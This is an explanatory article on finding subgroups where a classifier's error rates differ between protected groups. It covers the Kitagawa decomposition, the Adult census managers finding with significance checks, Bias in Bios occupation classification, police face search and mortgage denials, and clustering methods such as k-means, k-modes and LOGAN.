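# Finding subgroups in which a classifier's errors fall unequally on protected groups

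## What does it mean for an error disparity to concentrate in a subgroup?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and borrowers who will not. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness ask whether a classifier's mistakes fall more heavily on some people than on others. The usual check compares whole groups, such as all women with all men. But a classifier may make errors at nearly the same rate for women and men across a population and at very different rates for women and men in one occupation or age band. Researchers have developed several ways to find these disparities, most of which divide people into subgroups and measure the errors in each.

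### Two kinds of error

A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, across which unequal treatment is a concern. For example, a classifier might predict whether someone is a high earner, meaning they earn more than $50,000 a year. If high earners are the positive cases, missing one is a false negative, and labeling a low earner as a high earner is a false positive. The counts below are invented.

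| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high earners | 300 | 100 |
| High earners whom the classifier labels low | 60 | 30 |
| Truly low earners | 700 | 900 |
| Low earners whom the classifier labels high | 70 | 45 |
| False negative rate | 60/300 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 70/700 = 10% | 45/900 = 5% |

The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels negative. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive. Because the denominators differ, a group with fewer total mistakes can still have a higher error rate. This classifier makes fewer mistakes about women than about men (75 against 130), yet it is more likely to miss a high-income woman than a high-income man. If an employer uses the prediction to set a salary offer, the high earners the classifier missed lose out.

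The overall disparity is the difference in an error rate between two protected groups across the whole population. Here it is 10 percentage points for false negatives, to the disadvantage of women, and 5 points for false positives, in the other direction. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found the same pattern when they predicted incomes from real census data. Equalized odds, a well-known fairness criterion, requires both differences to be zero. Exact equality is hard to enforce or even verify, so Chen and colleagues measure the absolute difference, which they call the "level of discrimination". They concede that in some domains a difference in error rates may not be discriminatory, a possibility that the more neutral word "disparity" allows for.

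### Disparities inside a cluster

A subgroup is any set of people that a rule or algorithm picks out by their features. A cluster is a subgroup found by a clustering algorithm, which groups similar people together. The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, treats each person as a point whose coordinates are features such as age and years of schooling. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Standard k-means does not use the classifier's errors.

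Write ρₐ(c) for the error rate of protected group a in cluster c. The local disparity in that cluster is then

|ρ₀(c) − ρ₁(c)|

which is simply the overall disparity measured again with everyone outside the cluster left out. A disparity concentrates in a subgroup when the local disparity there is much larger than it is elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues found among managers in their income data.

An error disparity can be much larger within a subgroup than across the whole dataset. In *LOGAN*, Zhao and Chang (2020) compared the accuracy of a classifier that flags abusive comments on sentences that mention Black people and sentences that mention white people. The gap was 4.8 points. Splitting the sentences into two groups at random still gave a gap of 2.4 points, so the overall figure alone gave little reason to look further. Among sentences containing the word "racist", however, the gap was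 19 points.

### How local gaps add up to the overall gap

A group's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in the clusters, weighted by the share of the group in each cluster, sₐ(c). For false negative rates, this is the share of the group's truly positive members, since only they can be false negatives, and for false positive rates it is the share of its truly negative members. For example, if engineers make up 5% of all women but 30% of high-earning women, a classifier that predicts high earnings has a false negative rate for women in which engineers have a weight of 30%.

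In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two averages of this kind, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate in modern notation. With r₀ and r₁ for the two groups' overall error rates, it reads:

r₀ − r₁ = Σ s̄(c) · [ρ₀(c) − ρ₁(c)] + Σ ρ̄(c) · [s₀(c) − s₁(c)]

A bar marks the simple average of the two groups' values, and both sums run over all clusters. The left sum adds up the gaps within clusters, each weighted by the groups' average share. The right sum is the composition term, the part of the overall gap that arises because the two groups are spread differently over the clusters. The equation is exact if each person belongs to one and only one cluster and both groups appear in every cluster. Kitagawa wrote about death rates, and *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*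 uses the same formula for survival probabilities. It also applies to error rates, since they are probabilities too.

The gaps in the formula are signed, while the local disparity is an absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the overall disparity. Suppose two protected groups each have 100 high earners in cluster A and 100 in cluster B. In cluster A, the classifier misses 30% of the high earners in group 0 and 10% of those in group 1. In cluster B, these rates are reversed. Each group has 40 missed high earners out of 200, a false negative rate of 20%, so the overall disparity is zero even though the local disparity is 20 points in both clusters. In the formula, the within-cluster gaps come to ½ × 20 + ½ × (−20) = 0, and the composition term is zero because both groups' high earners are divided between the clusters in the same proportions.

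*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example of this cancellation. A population is split evenly among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier gives a positive label to exactly the Black men and the white women. Half of the men and half of the women get a positive label, as do half of the Black people and half of the white people, so checking either attribute alone reveals no disparity. If the true outcome is independent of race and sex, false positive rates are also 50% for men and for women overall, but 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women.

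Even without cancellation, a local disparity can be hard to see in the overall figure if the subgroup is small. For example, if a cluster holds 5% of each group's high earners and the two groups' error rates within it differ by 40 percentage points, it adds only 2 points to the overall disparity.

### When the whole gap comes from the spread

A classifier can also have an overall disparity without having one inside any cluster. For example, it might miss 40% of high earners in cluster A and 10% in cluster B, regardless of their group, so every local disparity is zero. If 80% of group 0's high earners are in cluster A and the rest are in cluster B, while group 1's are split 20% to 80%, the classifier misses 34% of group 0's high earners overall and 16% of group 1's.

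| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A: share of the group's high earners | 80% | 20% |
| Cluster A: false negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Cluster B: share of the group's high earners | 20% | 80% |
| Cluster B: false negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overall false negative rate | 34% | 16% |

The overall disparity is 18 points, and all of it sits in the composition term: 40 × 0.6 + 10 × (−0.6) = 18.

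The best-known real example of this arithmetic involves admissions rather than errors. In 1973 the six largest graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, recomputed the two rates with the same department weights for both sexes and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Kitagawa's formula gives a similar result. It splits the overall gap of about 14 points in favour of men into a composition term of nearly 18 points in favour of men and a within-department term of between 3 and 4 points in favour of women.

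We should expect a composition gap even from a very good classifier. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider a setting where the outcome depends on people's features in the same way in every group, and the groups differ only in how common those features are. Even the best possible predictor will generally perform better on average for some groups than for others. They recommend adding weighted comparisons, much like the Berkeley recalculation, to the ordinary comparison of groups. They also warn that if the data do not represent the population in question, either kind of comparison may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the data became skewed.

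A composition gap can still be harmful. In the table above, the classifier misses high earners in group 0 more than twice as often as those in group 1. The formula changes where to look for the cause. There is no point in searching for a feature that works differently for the two groups inside cluster A, because the classifier does badly there for both.

### A real gap taken apart

Most real disparities mix the two components. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the face-search software that British police were then using to compare photographs of unknown people with custody images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police ran about 25,000 such searches a month, and trained staff had to check every result by eye. A false positive here is a search that returns a match although the person is not in the database. It harms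 the person wrongly matched, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph.

At one setting of the software, the false positive rate was 3.8% for photographs of women and 1.5% for photographs of men. Dividing the test subjects by ethnicity gives a very different picture:

| | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | +9.5 points |
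| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | −2.3 points |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | +0.1 points |

The laboratory did not decompose the gap between the sexes, but its published rates and head counts are enough for a rough calculation. Excluding the 24 subjects of mixed or other ethnicity, for whom it gives no separate rates, the overall gap is about 2.5 points. Black subjects contribute 2.8 points, Asian subjects subtract 0.6, white subjects contribute almost nothing, and the composition term adds the remaining 0.2. The moderate overall gap between women and men therefore comes mostly from the difference between Black women and Black men. The reversal among Asian subjects is less certain because it was not statistically significant in the laboratory's test.

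These figures also depend on the software's threshold for declaring a match. A stricter threshold eliminated the false positives for every group, and therefore the disparity. But in searches where the software could have found the right person, it then did so 92% of the time, down from 99%.

### Two choices behind the numbers

Kitagawa's use of average shares is a convention, and other weights can give a different answer. In the earlier example where the gaps cancelled, the error rates for groups 0 and 1 were 30% and 10% in cluster A, and 10% and 30% in cluster B. If the rates stay the same but 80% of group 0's high earners are in cluster A and 80% of group 1's are in cluster B, both groups have an overall error rate of 26%. The within-cluster gaps then sum to 12 points against group 0 when weighted by group 0's shares, 12 points against group 1 when weighted by group 1's shares, and zero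 when weighted by the averages. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) raises the same problem for the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a regression method from economics that includes Kitagawa's formula as a special case, where changing the reference group can reverse the conclusion. The local disparities don't depend on the weights, so they are worth reporting alongside any decomposition.

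Whether a disparity counts as local depends on how people are divided into clusters. If everyone belongs to a single cluster, the whole disparity is within it. Finer clusters can reclassify part of a within-cluster gap as a composition effect. For example, a gap in error rates between high-earning women and men among health workers might vanish once nurses and surgeons form separate clusters, if the classifier tends to overlook well-paid nurses of both sexes and most of those nurses are women.

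### Unequal within a cluster, or worse than everyone else?

Two questions about clusters are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use the word "bias" for both. The first is in which cluster two protected groups fare differently, which requires comparing ρ₀(c) with ρ₁(c). The second is which cluster fares worse than everyone else, which requires comparing the error rate inside the cluster with the error rate outside it. Only the first comparison requires a record of each person's protected group.

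Zhao and Chang's "local group bias" is a gap between protected groups within a cluster. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a cluster of students differs from all other students. Its method is designed for auditors who have no data on protected attributes. They can apply it to an error rate or, as in the paper's audit, to the share of people an algorithm labels high-risk.

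The answers can differ completely. In the example where the gaps cancel and all the groups are of equal size, each cluster has a total false negative rate of 20%. Comparing each cluster with the rest therefore shows no difference, although the groups differ by 20 points within both clusters. In the example where the whole gap comes from how the groups are spread across the clusters, the same comparison picks out cluster A, which has a rate of 40% against 10% for the rest, while a search for local disparities finds none. In the census data, the gap between the sexes was widest among managers, even though the classifier missed a smaller share of high earners among managers than in other occupations, for both women and men.

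A cluster with a high error rate can still affect protected groups unequally through the composition term, but only if one group is over-represented in it. Checking this requires some information about the protected attribute, though aggregate statistics may be enough. Holstege and colleagues formed clusters without using migration background, then used aggregate statistics on it to see whether the flagged clusters matched the groups that the algorithm had disadvantaged.

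## What has been found by splitting people by occupation?

The finding about managers comes from Adult, a dataset of US Census Bureau survey records from 1994 that researchers use to test income predictors. Each row gives one person's age, education, marital status, occupation and other features, with a label for whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Chen and colleagues used 32,561 rows. A third of the people are women, and about 10% of the women and 30% of the men earned more than $50,000.

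### The managers experiment

Many of Adult's features are categories, so Chen and colleagues turned each category into a yes-or-no feature, such as "works as a manager", which gave 105 features in all. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each case, on 80% of the rows and tested it on the other 20%. They left sex out of the inputs, but Adult's relationship feature still partly reveals it by separating husbands from wives.

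The forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Its false positive rate was higher for men, at 11.1% compared with 3.3% for women.

To find where the false negatives differed most, Chen and colleagues split people on one feature at a time, putting everyone above the feature's average in one cluster and everyone below it in the other. With a yes-or-no feature, this separates the people with a "yes" from the people with a "no". This method cannot find a subgroup that takes two features to describe, such as managers without a degree. The split on executive and managerial occupations, which make up 12% of the sample, gave the false negative rates in the first two rows below.

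| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | 41.2% | 15.7% | 25.5 points |
| All other occupations | 54.3% | 46.1% | 8.2 points |
| Everyone | 44.8% | 38.8% | 6.0 points |

Among high earners in management, the classifier was 2.6 times as likely to miss a woman as a man, compared with 1.2 times in other occupations. Chen and colleagues note that the gap outside management is small even though men in those occupations are far more likely than women to be high earners (26% against 9%). They suggest that the features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women.

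### The rates do not average back

In the bottom row of the table, women fare worse in both clusters, by 25.5 and 8.2 points, yet the overall gap is only 6.0 points. This can happen only if a much larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men are managers, for whom the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

The required concentration follows from the averaging rule. If s is the share of a group's high earners who are managers, then

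men: 0.157s + 0.461(1 − s) = 0.388, so s = 0.24

women: 0.412s + 0.543(1 − s) = 0.448, so s = 0.73

The figure for men is plausible. The figure for women would mean that nearly three-quarters of high-earning women in the data were managers, which cannot be right given other numbers. Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.4 points for the women's overall rate, which implies about 232 high-earning women in the test set and so about 1,160 in all 32,561 rows. Brown University's *Analyzing the Adult (Census Income) Data Set*, a programming exercise, counts 4,066 managers of both sexes. Even if all of them were women, about 6,700 women would work in other occupations. At a base rate of 9%, about 600 of those would be high earners, so at most about half of the 1,160 could be managers.

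The real share is probably much lower. If women are a third of managers, as they are of the whole dataset, the same arithmetic gives about 310 high-earning women managers, or 27% of high-earning women, close to the men's 24%. This estimate is rough because rounding in the 9% figure alone could change the count by nearly 50 women in either direction.

With managers making up 27% of high-earning women, the two cluster rates for women average to about 51%, 6 points above the reported overall rate of 44.8%. On a single set of predictions, the two figures would match exactly, so the three rates cannot all come from the same test. The mismatch is most likely harmless, since two random test sets with 232 high-earning women each would often differ by that much. Chen and colleagues may have computed the cluster rates on a different random split from the overall rates, or averaged them over several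 splits, as they did when they studied the effect of training-set size. A misprint would also explain the mismatch.

The conclusion depends on which of the mismatched figures is wrong. If the cluster rates are right, the overall gap is about 12 points, twice the reported gap, and managers account for roughly half of it although they are only about a quarter of high earners. If instead the overall rate and the rate for other occupations are right, the false negative rate for women managers would be near 19%, and the gap among managers would almost disappear.

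### Could the gap be chance?

Even the overall gap is uncertain. Combining the intervals for the two sexes gives 6.0 points plus or minus 6.9, which includes zero.

For the managers, the usual check is the two-tailed z-test that Chen and colleagues describe in their appendix. It divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from one random test set to another:

standard error = √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )

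Here p₀ and p₁ are the false negative rates for women and men, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of high-earning women and men in the cluster. The men add little uncertainty because there are around 320 of them. Nearly all of it comes from the women, whose number Chen and colleagues do not report. The estimate of 310 women in the full data corresponds to 62 in the test set. The table shows the result for 62 and for some alternatives, the last of which is the number the implausible 73% would require.

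| High-earning women managers in the test set | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error | p-value after correction for 105 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.0 points | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 7.2 points | 3.5 | 0.045 |
| 62 | 6.6 points | 3.9 | 0.011 |
| 170 | 4.3 points | 5.9 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the classifier treated men and women managers alike. Searching through 105 splits makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance, and the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 105. With 62 women, the gap is still significant at the conventional 0.05 level after this correction, even if both sides of every split count as candidates. It would not be significant with fewer than about 50 women. The gap among managers is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a difference of 25 points suggests.

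The evidence that the gap is wider among managers than elsewhere is weaker. Chen and colleagues call the gap in other occupations "significantly smaller" but report no test of the difference. That difference is 17.3 points, and with 62 women managers its standard error is about 7.8 points, so the ratio of the difference to its standard error is 2.2. The ratio is at most 2.5 however the 232 high-earning women are divided between the clusters, and a correction for 105 splits requires about 3.5. The difference could therefore be called significant if managers had been suspected from the start, but not if they were found by searching.

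These calculations assume that the cluster rates come from one test set of about 6,500 people. If the rates are instead averages over many splits, they use more of the data and are more precise.

A better test would take very little work. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the dataset's official page, Adult has 48,842 rows. Chen and colleagues used the 32,561 rows of the standard training file and did not search the 16,281 rows of the standard test file. Those unsearched rows should contain about 580 high-earning women, two and a half times as many as the test set in the experiment. If the gaps there were the same size, the difference between managers and everyone else would be about 3.5 times its standard error, and a single planned comparison would need no correction for multiple testing.

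### The limits of Adult

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult dataset to the 1994 edition of an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households. Because the data are that old, more rows from the same file would not make the finding current. They also counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used the dataset.

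Ding and colleagues object mainly to the $50,000 cut-off. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile for the whole population but the 89th for women. A classifier that labeled every woman a low earner would therefore be right about nearly nine women in ten while missing every high-earning woman. This also explains why a standard model is more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), a pattern they call atypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

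To test how much the results depend on the income threshold, they rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with people's actual incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000. The difference in true positive rates between groups, which equals the difference in false negative rates, changed substantially. At high thresholds, there were too few high earners to estimate this difference precisely enough for useful comparisons. The gap found for managers might therefore be different at a threshold of $30,000.

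Adult also groups occupations coarsely, into only 14 categories. "Executive or managerial" covers both the head of a large company and the manager of a small shop. If women managers are more often in the second kind of job, the classifier may be failing to distinguish types of management that a finer list would separate. Brown University counts another 1,843 people with no recorded occupation, and a split between managers and everyone else puts them in "all other occupations" even if they were managers.

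Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, trained a random forest on Adult to demonstrate a new method for finding subgroups in which a model performs badly. Debelak searched over age, working hours, education and a randomly shuffled control feature, and added some of the disparities artificially to test whether the method would detect them. The search did not include occupation, so the results neither support nor undermine the finding about managers.

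### A larger replacement

Ding and colleagues proposed several new datasets to replace Adult. The closest equivalent is ACSIncome, which draws on the American Community Survey, a much larger and legally mandatory US survey. The prediction task is the same, but users can change the income threshold. The 2018 edition covers 1,664,500 working people over 16. About 37% of them, or some 600,000, earn more than the threshold, compared with fewer than 8,000 in the rows that Chen and colleagues used. Data from one state can be enough for many purposes. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), for example, uses the Californian data, which covers 195,665 people.

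One of ACSIncome's ten features is the survey's detailed occupation code, which has several hundred possible values. An auditor could use it to check whether the gap among managers comes from chief executives, food service managers or neither.

However, dividing the data among so many occupation codes offsets much of the benefit of having more of it. A test set containing a fifth of the 2018 edition would have roughly 120,000 high earners, or a few hundred per occupation code on average. For an occupation with 100 high-earning women and 100 high-earning men, and false negative rates near 40%, the standard error of the gap between those rates would be about 7 percentage points, no better than for the managers in Adult. The standard error would be larger for rarer occupations, and searching hundreds of codes requires a stricter correction for multiple comparisons than searching 105 features.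 It might be sensible to test broad occupational groups first and divide only those with a clear gap.

Ding and colleagues trained the same type of model on the rebuilt 1994 data and on ACSIncome for 2018, and found that it missed Black high earners more often than white ones in both. The false negative rates were 53.5% for Black people and 42.0% for white people in the older data, and 48.3% and 33.5% in the newer. Both groups' rates fell, but the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points, even though the newer dataset was more than 30 times as large. They also found that fairness measures varied widely between states, and that a model trained in one state could become more or less fair when tested in another. A gap among managers nationwide could therefore be absent in some states.

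### When occupation is the answer

In Adult and ACSIncome, occupation is one of the features used to predict income. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) predicted occupation itself. Recruiters who search the web for candidates have to work out what people do, and if a classifier fails to recognise a woman as a surgeon, she may miss an approach from an employer.

The researchers collected 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each began with a sentence naming one of 28 occupations. They removed that sentence, trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. If a classifier assigns a surgeon to another occupation, for example, that is a false negative.

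The gap among surgeons is thus a local disparity in a subgroup defined by the correct label, which limits how the finding can be used. An income predictor can treat managers differently because occupation is one of its inputs, but an occupation classifier would first have to identify the surgeons correctly.

One of the classifiers used only a list of the words in each biography. It recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, so its false negative rate was 16.5 points higher for women. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised.

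Surgeons fit a pattern across occupations. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifier recognised women relative to men, and it was more likely to miss men in occupations where they were the minority. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the correlation between this gap in recognition and the share of women for three ways of representing the text. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, retrained the classifiers and measured the correlation again.

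| Representation of the text | Correlation with gender words | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
| List of words used | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average of word embeddings (numerical codes for words' meanings) | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network that reads the words in order | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The correlation is stronger statistical evidence than the managers result because it uses every occupation rather than only the worst of many subgroups. If the 28 occupations were independent, even a correlation of 0.71 would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

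The same pattern does not seem to explain the gap among managers. On the estimates above, women are about 16% of high earners in management and 14% elsewhere. If the gap followed gender balance alone, it would be about the same in both clusters.

### Why deleting the pronouns was not enough

Gender words had some direct effect on the predictions. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender words, such as "she" for "he", the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of people, depending on how the text was represented. For instance, some women rappers were classified as models before the swap but not after it.

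Deleting the words altogether made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. But large gaps remained in some occupations, because the rest of the text still carried information about gender. Using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the stripped biographies. It was correct up to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. "Husband", "mother" and "women" were among the most predictive words, and the occupation classifier also gave "women" more weight after the pronouns were removed.

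De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the remaining gaps. Men and women may describe themselves differently, or they may specialise in different parts of the same occupation. In the second case, some of the gap may come from the different mix of specialties among men and women, but the dataset has no specialty labels with which to test this.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found a similar result for surgeons in the same dataset. It gave already trained models further training on the biographies (fine-tuning), and they recognised surgeons less often when the biography used "she" and "her". The finding therefore does not depend on the simpler classifiers of 2019, although a test on biographies from another source would be more informative.

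De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated use of such a classifier, with the people it recognised in one round becoming the candidates for the next. The minority gender's share shrank in each of the ten rounds. The simulation assumes that the gap widens as an occupation becomes less balanced, at the rate suggested by comparing different occupations. A single collection of biographies cannot show whether that would happen within one occupation over time.

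## How can clustering be made to find disparities?

Unlike the one-feature splits that Chen and colleagues used, clustering can find subgroups that take several features to describe. In the plain method, an auditor clusters people without using the classifier's errors, then measures the local disparity in each cluster. Disparity-aware clustering also uses the errors to form the clusters. This can reveal larger gaps, but it can also create gaps that are only artifacts of the clustering.

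### The plain method

Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, ran k-means on 99,524 mortgage applications from the Chicago area in 2023. They examined lenders' decisions rather than a classifier's errors, but the procedure is the same. They grouped applicants into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, then compared the denial rates of Black and white applicants within each cluster. The table below shows four of the clusters and omits the fifth, where the ratio in the last column was closer to 1.

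| Cluster | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | Difference | Black acceptance rate divided by white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily indebted | 84.9% | 76.8% | 8.1 points | 0.65 |
| Small loan relative to property value | 44.8% | 20.3% | 24.5 points | 0.69 |
| Highest income | 26.4% | 10.2% | 16.2 points | 0.82 |
| Upper-middle income | 25.0% | 9.0% | 16.0 points | 0.82 |

Which cluster is worst depends on whether disparity is measured as the difference between Black and white applicants' acceptance rates or as their ratio. The difference is largest among people with small loans relative to their property's value. The ratio is lowest among the heavily indebted, where lenders accepted 15% of Black applicants and 23% of white ones. Rathod and colleagues used the ratio because of the four-fifths rule in US law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact.

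Rathod and colleagues conclude that the disparities persist among financially similar applicants, which is a little strong. The cluster with the 24.5-point difference holds 15,680 people. They are more alike on the chosen features but not identical, so Black and white applicants within it may still differ in income or debt. The data also lack credit scores, as Rathod and colleagues acknowledge.

### What counts as similar

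Some features are unusable for practical reasons. The mortgage data include interest rates only for approved loans, so clustering on interest rate would have meant dropping every denied applicant. Other features can separate the groups being compared. If sex is a clustering feature, k-means may put men and women in different clusters, so they can't be compared within a cluster. Adult's relationship feature, which partly reveals sex, could have much the same effect.

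Occupation raises a further problem, because k-means works only on numbers. Numbering the occupations from 1 to 14 would place occupation 3 closer to occupation 4 than to occupation 12, even though the order is arbitrary. The usual solution is one-hot coding, which Chen and colleagues used. Each occupation becomes a yes-or-no feature, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two people with different occupations differ on exactly two of these features.

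The alternative is k-modes, a variant of k-means for categorical data. The distance between two people is the number of features on which they differ (the Hamming distance), and the centre of a cluster is the most common value of each feature. Numerical features such as age must first be grouped into bands.

Suppose a dataset includes Ana, a manager aged 40; Ben, a manager aged 52; and Cara, a nurse aged 42. The standard deviation of age is 12 years, and managers make up 12% of the data and nurses 2%.

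| Coding | Distance from Ana to Ben | Distance from Ana to Cara | Nearest to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years, occupation one-hot | 12.0 | 2.4 | Cara |
| Age in standard deviations, occupation one-hot | 1.0 | 1.4 | Ben |
| Age and one-hot features all in standard deviations | 1.0 | 7.8 | Ben |
| Ten-year age bands (35–44, 45–54) and occupation, counting mismatches | 1 | 1 | Tie |

If age is measured in years, a difference of a few years outweighs any difference in occupation, so k-means would produce age groups. Dividing age by its standard deviation lets occupation influence the clusters too. Standardising the one-hot features as well makes occupation dominate, especially rare occupations, because a yes-or-no feature that is nearly always "no" has a small standard deviation. People in a rare occupation, such as nurses, would end up far from everyone else. None of these codings is correct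 in itself, but an auditor who leaves age in years would have little chance of finding a gap among managers.

Holstege and colleagues combined the two approaches by converting their categories to one-hot features and then applying k-modes. As a side effect, a cluster's centre can lack a category, because the most common value of a yes-or-no feature is "no" unless at least half the cluster has a "yes". For example, if a cluster were 40% managers, 30% clerks and 30% nurses, its centre would have no occupation, and all three would be equally far from it.

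For text and images, the features are usually embeddings, which are lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its input. The choice of network also affects the results. Zhao and Chang clustered comments using embeddings from BERT, a general language model, and then from a version they had trained to detect toxic comments. With the general embeddings, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 76% to 90% across the k-means clusters, and the largest gap between comments mentioning men and comments mentioning women was 12.6 points. With the specialised embeddings, accuracy ranged from about 30% to more than 99%, but the largest gender gap was only 8.4 points. The specialised embeddings seem to group comments by how likely the classifier is to get them wrong. This helps to find clusters with many errors, but those may not be the clusters where accuracy differs between two protected groups.

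### How many clusters, and how small?

Statistical indices can suggest how many clusters to use, but they measure only how compact and well separated the clusters are. Rathod and colleagues tried two to eight clusters and scored each result by its silhouette, which is high when people are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Two clusters scored best, at 0.59, but they judged two or three too coarse for an audit. They chose five, which scored highest among the results with at least four clusters, at 0.42.

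Different methods can also produce very different clusters from the same data. In one of the two real-data examples in *Modal Clustering for Categorical Data* (2025), k-modes produced six clusters and latent class analysis, a statistical model for categories, produced three. Another standard method put every combination of values in its own cluster.

More clusters mean fewer people in each. Chen and colleagues had about 232 high-earning women in their test set. If ten clusters split them evenly, each would hold about 23. With a false negative rate near 40%, sampling error among the women alone would give each cluster's gap a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

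Most methods therefore set a minimum size. Rathod and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 30 members in a cluster, and Zhao and Chang required at least 20 from each protected group. These minimums are low, because with 20 people in each group and error rates near 40%, the standard error of the gap is about 15 percentage points. For false negative rates, the minimum should apply to truly positive cases, because a cluster with 200 women may include only 20 women who are high earners.

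Holstege and colleagues had data on far more people and could set a much higher minimum. They tried 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 and kept the one that gave the best-separated clusters in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the clusters on part of the data and scores them on the rest.

### LOGAN: rewarding gaps

Zhao and Chang's method, LOGAN, adds a reward for local disparities to k-means. Ordinary k-means looks for the clusters that minimise L_c, the sum of squared distances between each person (or comment) and the centre of their cluster. LOGAN minimises

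L_c + λ · L_b, where L_b = −Σ [ρ₀(c) − ρ₁(c)]²

The sum runs over the clusters, and ρ₀(c) and ρ₁(c) are the two protected groups' error rates in cluster c, as before. Because of the minus sign, wider gaps make the total smaller. Squaring the gaps favours a few wide ones over many narrow ones. λ sets the weight given to disparity relative to similarity. When λ is zero, LOGAN is ordinary k-means. A larger λ allows the members of a cluster to be more dissimilar if that widens a gap.

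In an invented example, clusters A and B each contain 20 comments that mention Black people. The classifier is right about 14 of them in A and 16 in B, and about 80% of the comments that mention white people in both clusters. One more comment mentions Black people, and the classifier gets it wrong. If the comment joins A, the squared accuracy gaps of the two clusters add up to 0.0178. If it joins B, they add up to 0.0115. With λ at 100, LOGAN puts it in A unless the squared distance to A's centre exceeds the squared distance to B's by more than 0.63. With λ at 1, that margin falls to 0.006, so the choice depends almost entirely on distance.

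The full procedure is as follows.

1. Choose ten starting centres with k-means++, a standard method that spreads them out.
2. Assign each comment to a cluster, then recalculate the centres.
3. Repeat step 2 until the clusters settle or the procedure reaches its iteration limit.
4. Merge small clusters into their nearest neighbours until every cluster has at least 20 comments or only five clusters remain.
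5. Measure the gap in each cluster that has at least 20 comments from each protected group.

The paper describes step 2 in the same words as ordinary k-means, and only the code shows how the extra term is handled. Zhao and Chang published that code as a modification of the k-means routine in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. LOGAN requires each comment's protected group, and it can use measures of performance other than accuracy.

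### Did LOGAN find more than k-means?

Zhao and Chang compared the two methods on a classifier of toxic comments with an overall accuracy of 90.2%. They tried λ values of 1, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the one that gave the most clusters with a gap. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the protected groups, in percentage points.

| | Overall | Worst k-means cluster | Worst LOGAN cluster |
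|---|---|---|---|
| Race (Black or white) | 4.8 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| Gender (men or women) | 1.8 | 12.6 | 23.1 |

For race, LOGAN's worst cluster was no worse than the one k-means found without any reward. The two clusters also had nearly the same topics, with "trump", "supremacists" and "kkk" among the most common words in both. Zhao and Chang point instead to the share of clusters with a gap of at least 5 points, which rose from 62.5% with k-means (five of eight clusters) to 75.0% with LOGAN (six of eight). The average gap in those clusters fell slightly, from 12.4 to 12.0 points.

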